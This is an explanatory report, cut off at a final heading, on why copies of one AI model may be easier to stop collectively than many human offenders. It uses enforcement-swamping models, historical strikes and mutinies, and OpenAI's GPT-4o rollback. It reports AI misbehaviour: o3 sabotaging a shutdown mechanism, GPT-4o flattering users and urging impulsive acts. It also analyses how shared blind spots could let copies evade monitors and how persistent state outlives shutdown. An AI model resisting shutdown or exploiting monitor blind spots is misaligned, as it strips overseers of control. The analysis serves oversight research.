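# Why copies of a single AI model may be easier to sanction collectively than many humans

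## One model, many copies: what the argument claims

One argument about how people could keep AI systems in check holds that large numbers do not protect copies of a single model from sanctions, because one measure can apply to all of them. Large groups of human rule-breakers often go unpunished because they outnumber the police and the courts, and stopping a thousand people who are breaking the same rule takes about a thousand arrests. Companies also run AI systems in large numbers, but if a thousand copies of one model all run on servers that its developer controls, a single decision may be enough to stop them.

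In this report, a *deviation* is conduct that an AI system's overseer has forbidden, or would forbid if the overseer knew about it. A *sanction* is any measure that stops, restricts or alters the offender afterwards, whether or not the offender feels anything. A *collective sanction* is a single measure that applies to every member of a group, including those who did nothing wrong. Collective sanctions are usually unjust and often impractical against people, but they are often the easiest response to deviations by copies of a model.

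### How a hosted model runs

A *model* is a trained AI system, and its *weights* are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that determine how it responds. Weights are data, so a developer can load the same set onto as many machines as it can afford. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests across such machines, describes the usual arrangement, in which a front-end scheduler receives every request and passes it to one of a pool of servers, each holding a replica of the model. A chatbot user's message therefore goes to whichever server the scheduler picks.

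The scheduler's choice mostly affects speed. While a server works on a request, it stores intermediate results in a temporary KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text twice. These caches can be large. *Vesta* reports 10 gigabytes for a single request of about 64,000 tokens (word fragments) on one model. Sending a follow-up question to the server that already holds the cache saves computation, but a busy service often can't do this. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) simulated several routing rules and found that assigning requests to servers in turn scatters the later turns of a conversation across the replicas. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who imagines one step of a conversation running in a data centre in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas.

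Such a conversation stays coherent because its text is sent with each new request. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, accidentally demonstrated this in 2026. Its programming tool, Claude Code, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history. On March 26 the company shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug cleared it at every turn instead. Although the weights had not changed, the model continued its tasks without the record of why it had started them, and users complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

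A *copy* is one running instance of a model, and it lasts about as long as its task. An *agent* is a copy together with its instructions, tools and memory, acting over many steps. Agents can also start further copies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a fictional Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet, and cites a real model, Kimi K2.5, that can direct up to 100 subagents. The *host* is whoever owns the computers that run the weights or store the agent's memory, such as the developer, a cloud company or a person with a laptop.

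### What a developer can change centrally

Shutting down a model means no longer running it, so that no copy responds. Developers do this routinely. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and on the company's own programming interface (API) they return a "not found" error. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, but the notice is for customers' benefit and isn't technically necessary. A developer that keeps a model's weights, as Anthropic does for retired models, can reverse a shutdown.

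One milder measure is a *rollback*, in which the developer replaces a model with an earlier version for all its users. Another is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product puts in front of every conversation, without changing the model's weights. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that capped the length of the model's replies. Together with other prompt changes, this made three models worse at coding, and the company removed it four days later. A couple of sentences had changed every copy running in that product, but they had no effect on the API, through which outside developers build agents with their own instructions. A sanction's *reach* is the share of deviating agents that it stops or changes, so a prompt edit can reach only the agents running in the edited product.

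A developer can also control where requests are routed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, 2025. A developer could deliberately use the same routing system to send suspect traffic to a different model or to none. Finally, it can close accounts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account, and blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

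None of this affects the *persistent state* an agent has already left elsewhere, meaning anything that outlasts the running copy, such as files, messages, accounts or passwords. Today's agents produce a great deal of it on computers their developers don't run. Claude Code, for example, works inside the user's software environment, and a browser version of Claude fills in forms on other companies' websites. Suppose an agent has saved a script that runs every night and left notes about its plans. Shutting down its model stops the agent, but the script still runs that night. Somebody with access to that computer has to find and delete both the script and the notes, and until then a different model could use the notes to continue the work.

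### Five premises

For one decision to deal with every offender, five things have to be true together.

1. **The deviating agents share the same weights.** Fine-tuned variants, which people make by training an existing model further, put this to the test.
2. **One party controls where the weights run.** The withdrawal of a whole fleet of driverless cars from the road is the test here.
3. **That party can detect the deviation.** A group of OpenAI agents that acted together in July 2026 tests this.
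4. **It is willing to act.** OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering update to its GPT-4o model shows a company acting on its own product. Government orders show what happens when someone else wants the model gone.
5. **Nothing that matters survives outside the model.** Agents that keep their memory on their owners' machines are the hard case.

If all five hold, a single shutdown reaches 100% of the deviating copies, whether there are ten or ten million. Some failures only reduce that percentage. If 900 of a thousand deviating agents run on the developer's servers and 100 run on someone else's, the developer's shutdown reaches 90%. Failures of detection or will reduce it to zero, because a developer that never notices a deviation, or decides to tolerate it, doesn't shut down any copies.

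Copies that share weights tend to share faults, which supports the first premise in a way that has no close human parallel. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that errors can be "duplicated across conversations". It suggests that Claude picture a thousand users sending the same message, because Claude's decisions resemble policies more than individual choices. If the policy is bad, the copies that have not yet misbehaved may just not have met the situation that triggers the misbehavior. Sanctioning all of them is then less arbitrary than sanctioning a whole crowd of people. It is harder to say how far this applies to agents with different instructions and memories.

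A developer may share control over a model's weights with other companies, even if it keeps the model private. Amazon and Google both offer Claude models on platforms they operate, and Anthropic notes that those platforms set their own retirement schedules. Urgently stopping a dangerous model there would therefore require a second company's agreement, though the separate schedules don't prove that either company would refuse. The argument doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. *The Closing Window* (2026) observes that it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from running them.

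Detection looks like the weakest premise on current evidence. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, struggled at first to distinguish them from ordinary grumbling, and did not fix the last of the three causes until April 20. Deliberate misconduct is harder to catch than these innocent faults, which nobody was hiding. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

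The monitor in this test evidently had blind spots. If it had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack on each try, only about one attack in a thousand would escape ten tries in a row, but 20 out of 40 did. This matters for copies because a monitor with a blind spot for a forbidden move will miss it however many copies make it. A thousand copies would give the monitor a thousand chances to catch the move, and so expose them all, only if its misses were a matter of chance.

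A developer may have good reasons to hesitate before sanctioning every copy of a model. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems in AI safety, points out that a shutdown procedure that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for all of them at once. A hospital can manage when one doctor takes a sick day, but not when the whole staff takes the same day off. The more heavily people depend on a model, the more a collective sanction harms those who did nothing wrong. A company can decide in advance what to do when it is unsure. Under OpenAI's new procedure, according to Axios, staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

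### "There is no single plug"

A common reply is that nobody can simply switch such a system off. According to Axios, a company could turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them, and "There's no single plug to pull." Engineers build them that way on purpose. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that saying a software design has a single point of failure is a devastating criticism, and that engineers openly plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines.

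Shutdown is an instruction that many machines carry out, so it requires a single authority but not a single location. Redundancy protects a service against machine failures and would be a serious problem for anyone who tried to stop a model by cutting cables. It offers no protection against the operator, who decides which model the machines run. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and still routinely changes or retires models. The kill switch in a US bill on AI would also work through the operator. The German broadcaster DW explains that it would involve no physical switch, and that the company concerned would disable or throttle a number of technical processes.

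This answer doesn't fully resolve the objection. An instruction to many machines can fail on some of them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* warns that the few agents left running after a general shutdown might act very unsafely without the rest of the system around them, so a shutdown that is 99% complete may be less safe than it sounds. Agents might also interfere with the switch. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model had access to the mechanism in those experiments. Models normally can't tamper with a scheduler that stops accepting requests, and the argument depends on developers keeping it that way.

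### Stopping is not the same as deterring

Punishment is supposed to do at least two things. Prison, for example, stops the offender for a while, and the prospect of prison discourages others. The claim about copies concerns only stopping the offender.

Arbel and colleagues defend a much more ambitious view, that law can deter AI agents directly. They argue that competent agents pursue goals, so an agent will refrain from a harmful act if the expected sanction would, on balance, set back its goals. The argument does not assume that the agent is conscious. But the sanction has to fall on the right party. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content so long as one of them gets what she wants, only punishing both will work. Anyone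 who hopes to deter copies of a model has to know which case they resemble, and nobody yet has a reliable way to find out.

Stopping them requires no such knowledge. Arbel and colleagues begin their article by asking which AI did it, but a developer can stop the culprit without answering that question by shutting down the whole model, provided that the culprit was running on it. The claim about reach would hold even if no AI system ever responded to a threat.

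Threats could backfire. In the Palisade experiments, researchers sometimes told the model that the computer held its only copy and that it would never run again after a shutdown. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told this. Anthropic relies on training instead, and in its constitution it asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately in charge to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems.

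## Why many human offenders can escape punishment, and what one switch changes

In *When Brute Force Fails*, a study of crime policy, Mark Kleiman (2005) uses the term *enforcement swamping* for the protection that rule-breakers get from their numbers. When offenses become more common and enforcement doesn't grow to match, each offender's risk of punishment falls, which tempts more people to offend.

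Kleiman's main example is a parking lot. A thousand commuters can each pay $10 a day to park legally, or they can park free in spaces meant for shoppers and risk a $30 ticket. The only ticket-writer can write 100 tickets a day. If all 1,000 commuters park illegally, each has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket, so parking illegally costs an average of $3 a day, less than the $10 fee. But if everyone else parks legally, a lone offender is certain to pay $30 instead of $10.

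Both patterns are stable because nobody gains by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Kleiman places the first pattern in Boston and the second in Minneapolis. With his numbers, the tipping point between them is 300 illegal parkers, where the average cost of tickets equals the $10 fee. Above 300, parking illegally is cheaper than paying the fee, so more people do it. Below 300, it costs more than the fee, so people stop until nobody parks illegally.

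In 1997, the economist Alexander Tabarrok made a similar argument about crime in general in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions*. He pointed out that an offender's chance of punishment, which standard economic models treated as fixed, falls as total crime rises, because the police run short of time, the courts clog up and overcrowded prisons release people early. Each person's crime therefore slightly lowers the risk for everyone else who offends. In one version of his model, with n people, a change that tempts one of them to offend more eventually raises total crime by n times that person's initial response. That version assumes people react strongly to one another, so it isn't a forecast for any real city, but it shows how a seemingly minor event could set off a riot. Tabarrok applied the same reasoning to strikes and revolutions, where each participant's risk falls as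 more people take part, even if the revolution fails.

This depends on enforcement capacity staying roughly fixed while offenses multiply. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, explain that it usually does because police forces and tax offices rely on human employees and can't hire more at short notice. A tax inspector may have promised to audit every return that claims more than $100,000 in deductions, but if unusually many arrive, some will go unaudited. Governments face the same limit on a larger scale. Huckfeldt (1989), who built an earlier mathematical model of coercion and compliance, argued that at some level of disobedience a state's coercive response must peak and then decline. He regarded this as the definition of popular control in a democracy, and as the definition of revolution outside one. Swamping therefore protects people who break the law whether the law is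 good or bad.

### A hundred people and ten punishments

Suppose 100 people are subject to a rule and the authority can punish at most 10 of them. Each person gains 1 by offending, and each punishment is a loss of 5. If 10 or fewer people offend, the authority punishes all of them, and each ends up 4 worse off. If V people offend, where V is more than 10, each has a 10/V chance of being punished, so each one's expected loss from punishment is 5 × 10/V, or 50/V.

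An offender comes out ahead when the expected loss, 50/V, is less than the gain of 1, so the number of offenders, V, must be greater than 50. Each offender can expect to lose 2.5 if there are 20 of them, but only 0.5 if all 100 people offend, so all 100 have reason to continue. The two stable outcomes are that nobody offends and that everybody does, with the tipping point at 50 offenders.

An authority facing 100 offenders could try temporarily increasing its capacity to punish. If it could punish 21 people instead of 10, offending would no longer be worthwhile even if everyone did it (the expected loss would be 1.05). Once people had noticed this and stopped, the authority could cut its capacity back to 10. Tabarrok used this logic to defend the governor of Indiana, who had sent state troopers into the city of Gary to control crime. Critics objected that the troopers couldn't stay forever.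 Tabarrok replied that a temporary crackdown can have a permanent effect if it pushes a place past its tipping point.

Kleiman and Beau Kilmer showed in 2009 that an authority may not need the extra capacity. According to the abstract of their paper, which appears in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), tipping a system from high to low offending takes less punishment if the punishment is concentrated on some offenders than if it is spread evenly, especially if warnings come first. Kleiman explains the reasoning with a two-person example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. Al and Bob can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, and the authority can punish only one of them per round. If both break the rule, each faces a 50% chance of the penalty, an expected cost of $7.50. That is less than $10,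 so both break it. Suppose the authority then announces that if both offend, it will punish Al. Al obeys because he would otherwise be certain to be punished. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished himself, so he obeys too, and the authority punishes nobody.

The same method works on the 100 people. The authority numbers them and announces that it will always punish the ten offenders with the lowest numbers. The first ten are certain to be punished if they offend, so they have no reason to do so, whatever anyone else does. Once they stop, the same is true of people 11 to 20, and so on to the end of the list. If everyone believes the announcement and thinks it through, the authority never has to punish anyone. If people learn only from being punished themselves, it has to punish the first sixty, ten at a time. The remaining 40 offenders would each face a 25% risk of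 punishment even if enforcement were random, with an expected loss of 1.25, so they have reason to stop without further pressure.

Real programs have tried this. Kleiman cites HOPE, a scheme for enforcing probation rules, and a drug crackdown in High Point that relied on few arrests. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review, describes such programs as combining direct, explicit warnings to particular people with swifter and more certain punishment. Real offenders may not respond as quickly as Al and Bob, though. *Dynamics of Deterrence* (2026), an economics paper with almost the same title as Kleiman and Kilmer's, finds that people's past choices about crime and work limit how far they respond to a change in punishment policy.

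Kleiman also admits that offenders could undo the authority's success if they coordinated. If all 1,000 commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day, they would swamp the single ticket-writer again. He doesn't worry much about this, because commuters would have to hold a meeting or form a conspiracy. Copies of a model might not need a meeting, because the same situation could lead a thousand of them to deviate at once without communicating. Copies could therefore swamp an authority that had to deal with them one at a time more easily than people could.

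### What one switch changes

Now suppose the authority has a switch that stops every offender it reaches at once. The authority uses the switch with probability q, and the switch reaches a fraction c of offenders. If an offender loses 5 when stopped, the expected loss is 5qc, which doesn't depend on V. For example, if the authority uses the switch half the time and it reaches 90% of offenders, each can expect to lose 5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.25, whether there are ten offenders or ten million.

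The tipping point also disappears. With a gain of 1, offending is worthwhile for everyone if qc is below 0.2 and for nobody if it is above. Offenders are no safer in a larger crowd, and the authority doesn't need to reduce their number in stages.

Using the 5 in the formula requires assuming that offenders weigh costs and benefits, which is reasonable for commuters but uncertain for AI systems. A reader who doubts that copies respond to threats can leave out the 5 and treat the product qc as the expected share of deviating agents that the overseer stops. If 1,000 agents deviate, an authority that can handle ten cases stops 1% of them, while the switch in the example stops 45% on average.

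An authority with ten punishments reliably punishes ten people. A switch that can stop all 100 offenders, but is used only one time in ten, also stops ten on average, but nine times out of ten it stops none. When a large group of people swamps an authority, a few are punished and most escape. A switch stops the whole group or nobody, so the outcome depends largely on whether somebody decides to use it.

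A full shutdown is also a blunt penalty. Economists have long argued that the law should punish lesser crimes less severely, so that an armed robber still has something to lose by committing murder. Bond and Hagerty find that this argument is strongest during a crime wave, when some leniency toward moderate offenses is always worthwhile in their model. If AI agents respond to incentives at all, a developer that shut the model down for every deviation would give an agent that had already committed a small one no reason to avoid larger ones. The developer could respond more mildly by rolling the model back or changing its system prompt.

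### When numbers work against the offenders

So far q has been a fixed number, but large groups are harder to hide. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of detecting each deviating copy, independently of the others. The chance of missing all V copies is 0.99^V, so the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.99^V. This is 63% for 100 copies and more than 99.99% for 1,000.

If the overseer flips the switch whenever it notices anything, and the switch reaches every copy, offenders in a large group are more likely to be punished than those in a small one, the reverse of ordinary policing. The table uses the same gain of 1 and penalty of 5 as before.

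| Offenders | Expected loss for each, with ten separate punishments | Chance of noticing at least one | Expected loss for each, with one switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 10% | 0.48 |
| 23 | 2.17 | 21% | 1.03 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 39% | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 63% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | over 99.99% | 5.00 |

Under these assumptions, offending is worthwhile for people punished separately only in groups of more than 50. For copies subject to the switch, it is worthwhile only in groups of 22 or fewer.

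False alarms complicate this. If 10,000 well-behaved copies each have a one-in-10,000 chance of triggering an alert by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm is again 63%. No developer would shut down a popular model at every alert. It might wait for three alerts instead, which cuts the chance of a mistaken shutdown to about 8% but also cuts the chance of catching 100 deviating copies from 63% to about 8%. A group of 1,000 would still set off at least three alerts 99.7% of the time, so a cautious overseer can catch large groups but will miss many smaller ones.

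Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A thousand human burglars will make different mistakes, so at least one will probably leave a fingerprint. Copies of one model may all hide their misconduct in the same way, and a monitor with blind spots like those in Anthropic's test could miss every one of them.

A shared blind spot can make a group much harder to detect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the copies' method falls into a blind spot, where the monitor never catches anyone, and otherwise a 2% chance of catching each copy. The average chance per copy is still 1%, but the overseer now notices a group of 100 only 43% of the time, and no group, however large, more than 50% of the time. If the monitor catches either all the copies or none of them, a million are no easier to detect than one. The 50% is an assumption to illustrate the arithmetic, not a measurement.

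The copies work for different users on different tasks, which restores some independence. A user who notices something odd doesn't share the automatic monitor's blind spots. Discovering one copy's disguise also helps expose others in a way that catching one burglar doesn't, because once the developer understands the disguise, it can search every other copy's records for it.

### The cost of switching off

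A developer that detects a deviation still has to decide whether to withdraw the model, which is expensive if the model is widely used. If a share s of N copies is deviating, and each deviating copy does harm h, then leaving the model running does total harm s × N × h. If withdrawal costs k for every copy, deviating or not, the total cost is N × k. Withdrawal is worthwhile when the total harm exceeds the total cost. N cancels out, so this happens when s is greater than k/h.

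If h is 10 and k is 2, the threshold is 20%. With 1,000 copies in use, withdrawal costs 2,000. If 150 copies deviate, they do 1,500 in harm, and a developer that considers only costs will tolerate it. If 250 deviate, the harm is 2,500 and withdrawal is worthwhile. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured h or k for a real model.

If an overseer switches a model off only when the share of deviating copies reaches a threshold, the well-behaved copies give offenders back some of the protection that the switch took away. If a million copies are in use and 1% of them deviate, there are 10,000 offenders. An overseer with even a small independent chance of catching each would almost certainly catch at least one, but with a threshold of 20%, it would still leave the model running. A small deviating share of a widely used model may therefore be safer from shutdown than a large share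 of an obscure one, even if it contains far more offenders.

The threshold is lower if the developer can roll back to a good earlier version instead of shutting down, because its customers then lose much less. If that reduces k from 2 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 5%. Serious harm also lowers it. At h = 1,000 and k = 2, acting is worthwhile once more than one copy in 500 is deviating. The developer may also be able to stop only the copies in one product, or those doing one kind of task, and leave the rest running.

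If outsiders suffer three quarters of the harm and the developer pays the whole cost of withdrawal, the developer's own threshold for withdrawing the model rises from 20% to 80%. This is one reason a government might order a withdrawal that the developer wouldn't choose.

It is also hard to know what share of the copies to count as deviating. If the other copies have the same fault, a developer that counts only today's offenders will underestimate the harm and wait too long to act.

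### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

Human authorities can sometimes sanction thousands of people at once. Strikes are a useful test case because strikers rely on their numbers. An employer that could easily replace one absent worker may be unable to operate without most of its workforce.

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 US air traffic controllers walked out, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. As federal employees, they could not legally strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return or forfeit their jobs. Reagan (1981) recorded in his *Diary Entry* for that day that he read the press a statement quoting the written oath not to strike that every controller had signed.

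Most of the strikers stayed out. On August 5 Reagan fired 11,345 of them, a figure the Reagan Foundation gives alongside his *Diary Entry* for that day. About 13,000 had gone on strike, so perhaps 1,600 returned before the deadline, although the two figures may come from different counts. The ultimatum resembled the warnings that Kleiman recommends, but Reagan could carry out his threat against everybody, so he didn't need to choose whom to punish first.

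The government could punish so many strikers because it dismissed them. Prosecuting 11,000 people would have taken thousands of court cases, whereas an employer can end thousands of jobs with one decision, much as a developer can shut down every copy of a model. The government could also easily identify the strikers, since they weren't at work. Controllers who had stayed at their posts kept their jobs, so the government punished many individual offenders, not controllers as a group.

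The government also had to keep planes flying. h2g2's *The 1981 US Air Traffic Controllers Strike*, an entry in a community-written encyclopedia and so a weaker source than the others, reports that about 3,000 supervisors and 900 military controllers joined the non-striking staff. They were ready to work 60-hour weeks, and about half of scheduled flights took off during the 48 hours. By August 5 traffic had risen to 75% of normal. That afternoon, according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1981), Reagan told reporters this was a sign the country was "not faced with disaster". In his diary he wrote that the government had discovered it had about 6,000 more controllers than it needed.

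The following years didn't bear out his optimism. The fullest account is *Aviation Safety* (1986), by the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. Reagan had fired about 70% of the 16,200 controllers employed before the strike. The number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400, and had recovered only to about 9,300 by September 1985.

Training a controller to full qualification had normally taken four to five years. The government cut this to about half by waiving some promotion rules, but only around half of the new recruits got through the training. GAO surveyed controllers and supervisors at 74 major facilities. Most rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better, but they also reported overwork at busy times and worries about keeping it safe. The Flight Safety Foundation, an outside body that GAO consulted, concluded that the system was less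 safe than before the strike. GAO recommended that the government restrict air traffic until staffing recovered.

By July 1987 the workforce had reached the 15,000 that Congress required, but GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) reports that fewer controllers were handling considerably more traffic than before the strike. In September 1990 there were 10,800 fully qualified controllers, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to GAO's *Limited Success Rebuilding Staff and Finalizing Aging Aircraft Plan*. Even in October 1991, ten years after the dismissals, GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) put the total number of controllers about 4% below target. The strikers couldn't help fill the gap because Reagan had banned the government from rehiring them as controllers. President Bill Clinton lifted the ban in August 1993, and by 2006 about 850 of them had returned,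 according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*.

In the formula, k was high. The government acted anyway, partly because supervisors and soldiers could cover the worst of the shortage and partly because it badly underestimated how long the shortage would last. A developer that withdraws a model may be in a better position. Replacing a fired controller takes years of training, but a developer that has kept an earlier version of its model can run that version, already fully trained, on every server. Customers would still lose anything they depended on that only the newer version could do.

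### The French army mutinies of 1917

In the spring of 1917, French soldiers began refusing to go to the front line. Loez (2010), in *14-18, les refus de la guerre*, lists more than a hundred incidents between late April and early September, involving anywhere from a handful of men to about 2,000. Many demanded leave or an end to the war. Some sang the Internationale and tried to reach Paris, while others stayed respectful toward their officers but refused to move.

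*Quelle mémoire pour les fusillés de 1914-1918* (Prost, 2013), a report by Prost and other historians for the French government, puts the number of mutineers at 40,000 to 80,000. The army shot about 30 of them, so a mutineer's risk of execution was between about one in 1,300 and one in 2,700. Courts martial passed many more death sentences, but the authorities commuted over 500 of them. Even the risk of being sentenced to death was only about one in 75 to one in 150. Mutineers could also face prison or forced labor, so these figures understate their total risk of punishment.

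In response to the mutinies, and at General Pétain's request, the government made executions easier by suspending, at least in principle, condemned men's right to appeal between June 8 and July 13. About 30 executions followed. But Prost explains that trying and convicting all the mutineers was out of the question. After unrest at Blérancourt, General Franchet d'Espèrey ordered his officers to pick ten men for court martial. Loez places two mutinies there, with roughly 450 participants in total by his estimates, so the ten men amounted to about one in 45.

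In Kleiman and Kilmer's model, concentrated enforcement works because the authority announces in advance whom it will punish first, so those people know that offending is a mistake. Punishing a few French soldiers as an example was similar, but a soldier had no way of knowing whether his officers would pick him, and he could reasonably expect them to pick someone else. Prost writes that commanders had prized exemplary punishment until they discovered that its effect was largely illusory.

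Officers could sometimes deal with mutineers as a group. Loez records that the army surrounded and arrested about 400 together, and that about 450 others, hiding in an underground quarry, gave in to an ultimatum. On other occasions officers negotiated, or gave the men the rest they were asking for. The army could overpower a regiment, but it still needed those soldiers to fight. Reagan could replace the striking controllers with supervisors and military controllers, and could accept losing a quarter of air traffic. A general who imprisoned 40,000 infantrymen would have had to find another 40,000 to hold their trenches.

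## OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update

Unlike the French army, an AI developer can keep a fully trained replacement in storage. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models people talk to in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and the new version flattered them. Five days after it began releasing the update, OpenAI had put everyone back on the previous version.

AI researchers call this kind of flattery *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model may exploit the quirks of the people judging it to make its answers look better without improving them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides complimenting people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg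 in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The flattery therefore departed from the spec, even though training had rewarded it.

### How the training went wrong

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To make an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The resulting model depends heavily on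 how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training scores answers only for accuracy and user approval. A frank answer gets 8 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 30% it still does, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40% the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. If OpenAI started at 20% and separately tested two changes that each added ten percentage points, both would look harmless, but combining them would train the model to flatter users.

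OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

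The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the responses that flattered them. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which it had also just added to the training. If that feedback favors agreeable answers, it will push a model toward flattery in training and then raise that model's score in the test. Testing with more users wouldn't correct this bias, since most of them would share it.

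### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. The company watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that a post on the company's community forum dates to April 29, announced that ChatGPT users were back on an earlier version.

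About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so each day of delay exposed a great many people. Even if each of them came only once a week, an average day would have brought more than 70 million, though some would have been using other models. Detection was the slow part. OpenAI took about three of the five days to be sure it had a problem, even though nobody was hiding anything and millions of users could see the evidence. It then had a partial remedy in place within hours.

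The rollback wasn't instant either. OpenAI spread it over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. If it moved traffic at a steady rate, half of all requests would still have gone to the flawed version after 12 hours. That delay is tolerable for flattery but would be long for an agent breaking into computer systems. In an emergency, OpenAI could presumably move faster if it was willing to let ChatGPT fail for some users, but the April case doesn't show how much faster.

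### Why this case was easy

The withdrawal is the clearest case supporting the argument that copies of a model may be easier to sanction collectively than many humans. The fault was in one set of weights, run by one company that had a usable earlier version. OpenAI made one decision to replace every copy of the faulty version in ChatGPT, including copies that had only done harmless tasks such as correcting spelling. It didn't have to work out which conversations had gone wrong.

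The loss from withdrawing each copy, k in the earlier formula, was also tiny. Users had had the update for less than a week, hardly anyone had come to depend on it, and OpenAI had considered it too subtle to announce in advance.

None of the copies resisted the rollback. GPT-4o was answering questions in a chat window and couldn't interfere with the servers that ran it, and its flattery wasn't part of a plan that the rollback would have disrupted. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer can correct every copy at once, but weak evidence about what would happen with a model that hid its misbehavior or tried to prevent its removal.

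### What a rollback leaves behind

Replacing a model changes only the answers users get afterward. If someone quit a job on April 26 because ChatGPT encouraged it, withdrawing the update did not give them the job back. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and the effects of such advice are the hardest to reverse.

The rollback left users' existing chats in place. If a user returned to one of these chats, the restored model would have had several pages of flattery to continue from, and it might have changed the tone or followed the same pattern. ChatGPT can also keep details about a user between conversations, and OpenAI found that this memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. If the flawed version had stored a flattering description of someone, rolling back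 the weights alone wouldn't have removed it.

OpenAI stores ChatGPT's conversations and memories, so it could search or delete them, but it can't do that with an email that a user copied out of ChatGPT and sent.

A rollback also works only if the earlier version doesn't have the fault. OpenAI made the modest claim that the restored GPT-4o was "more balanced". Since staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, the older version may well have had a milder form of the fault. The company evidently didn't think the rollback was enough, because it also promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

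OpenAI noticed this fault within days, so it had to undo only one update. Suppose instead that a fault enters a model in its third version and nobody notices until the eighth. The fourth to seventh versions probably have it too, so the developer must return to the second and lose the improvements from six updates, including any safety fixes. Customers who have built products around the eighth version may find that the second can't do what they need.

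Restoring an earlier version may not remove a fault. OpenAI builds its updates by further training a base model, so a fault in the base model may be present in every update built on it. If so, the developer would have to train the fault out, use a different model or stop the service. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances is especially difficult, since an earlier version may seem free of it only because those circumstances hadn't come up yet.

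### Removing the same model for good

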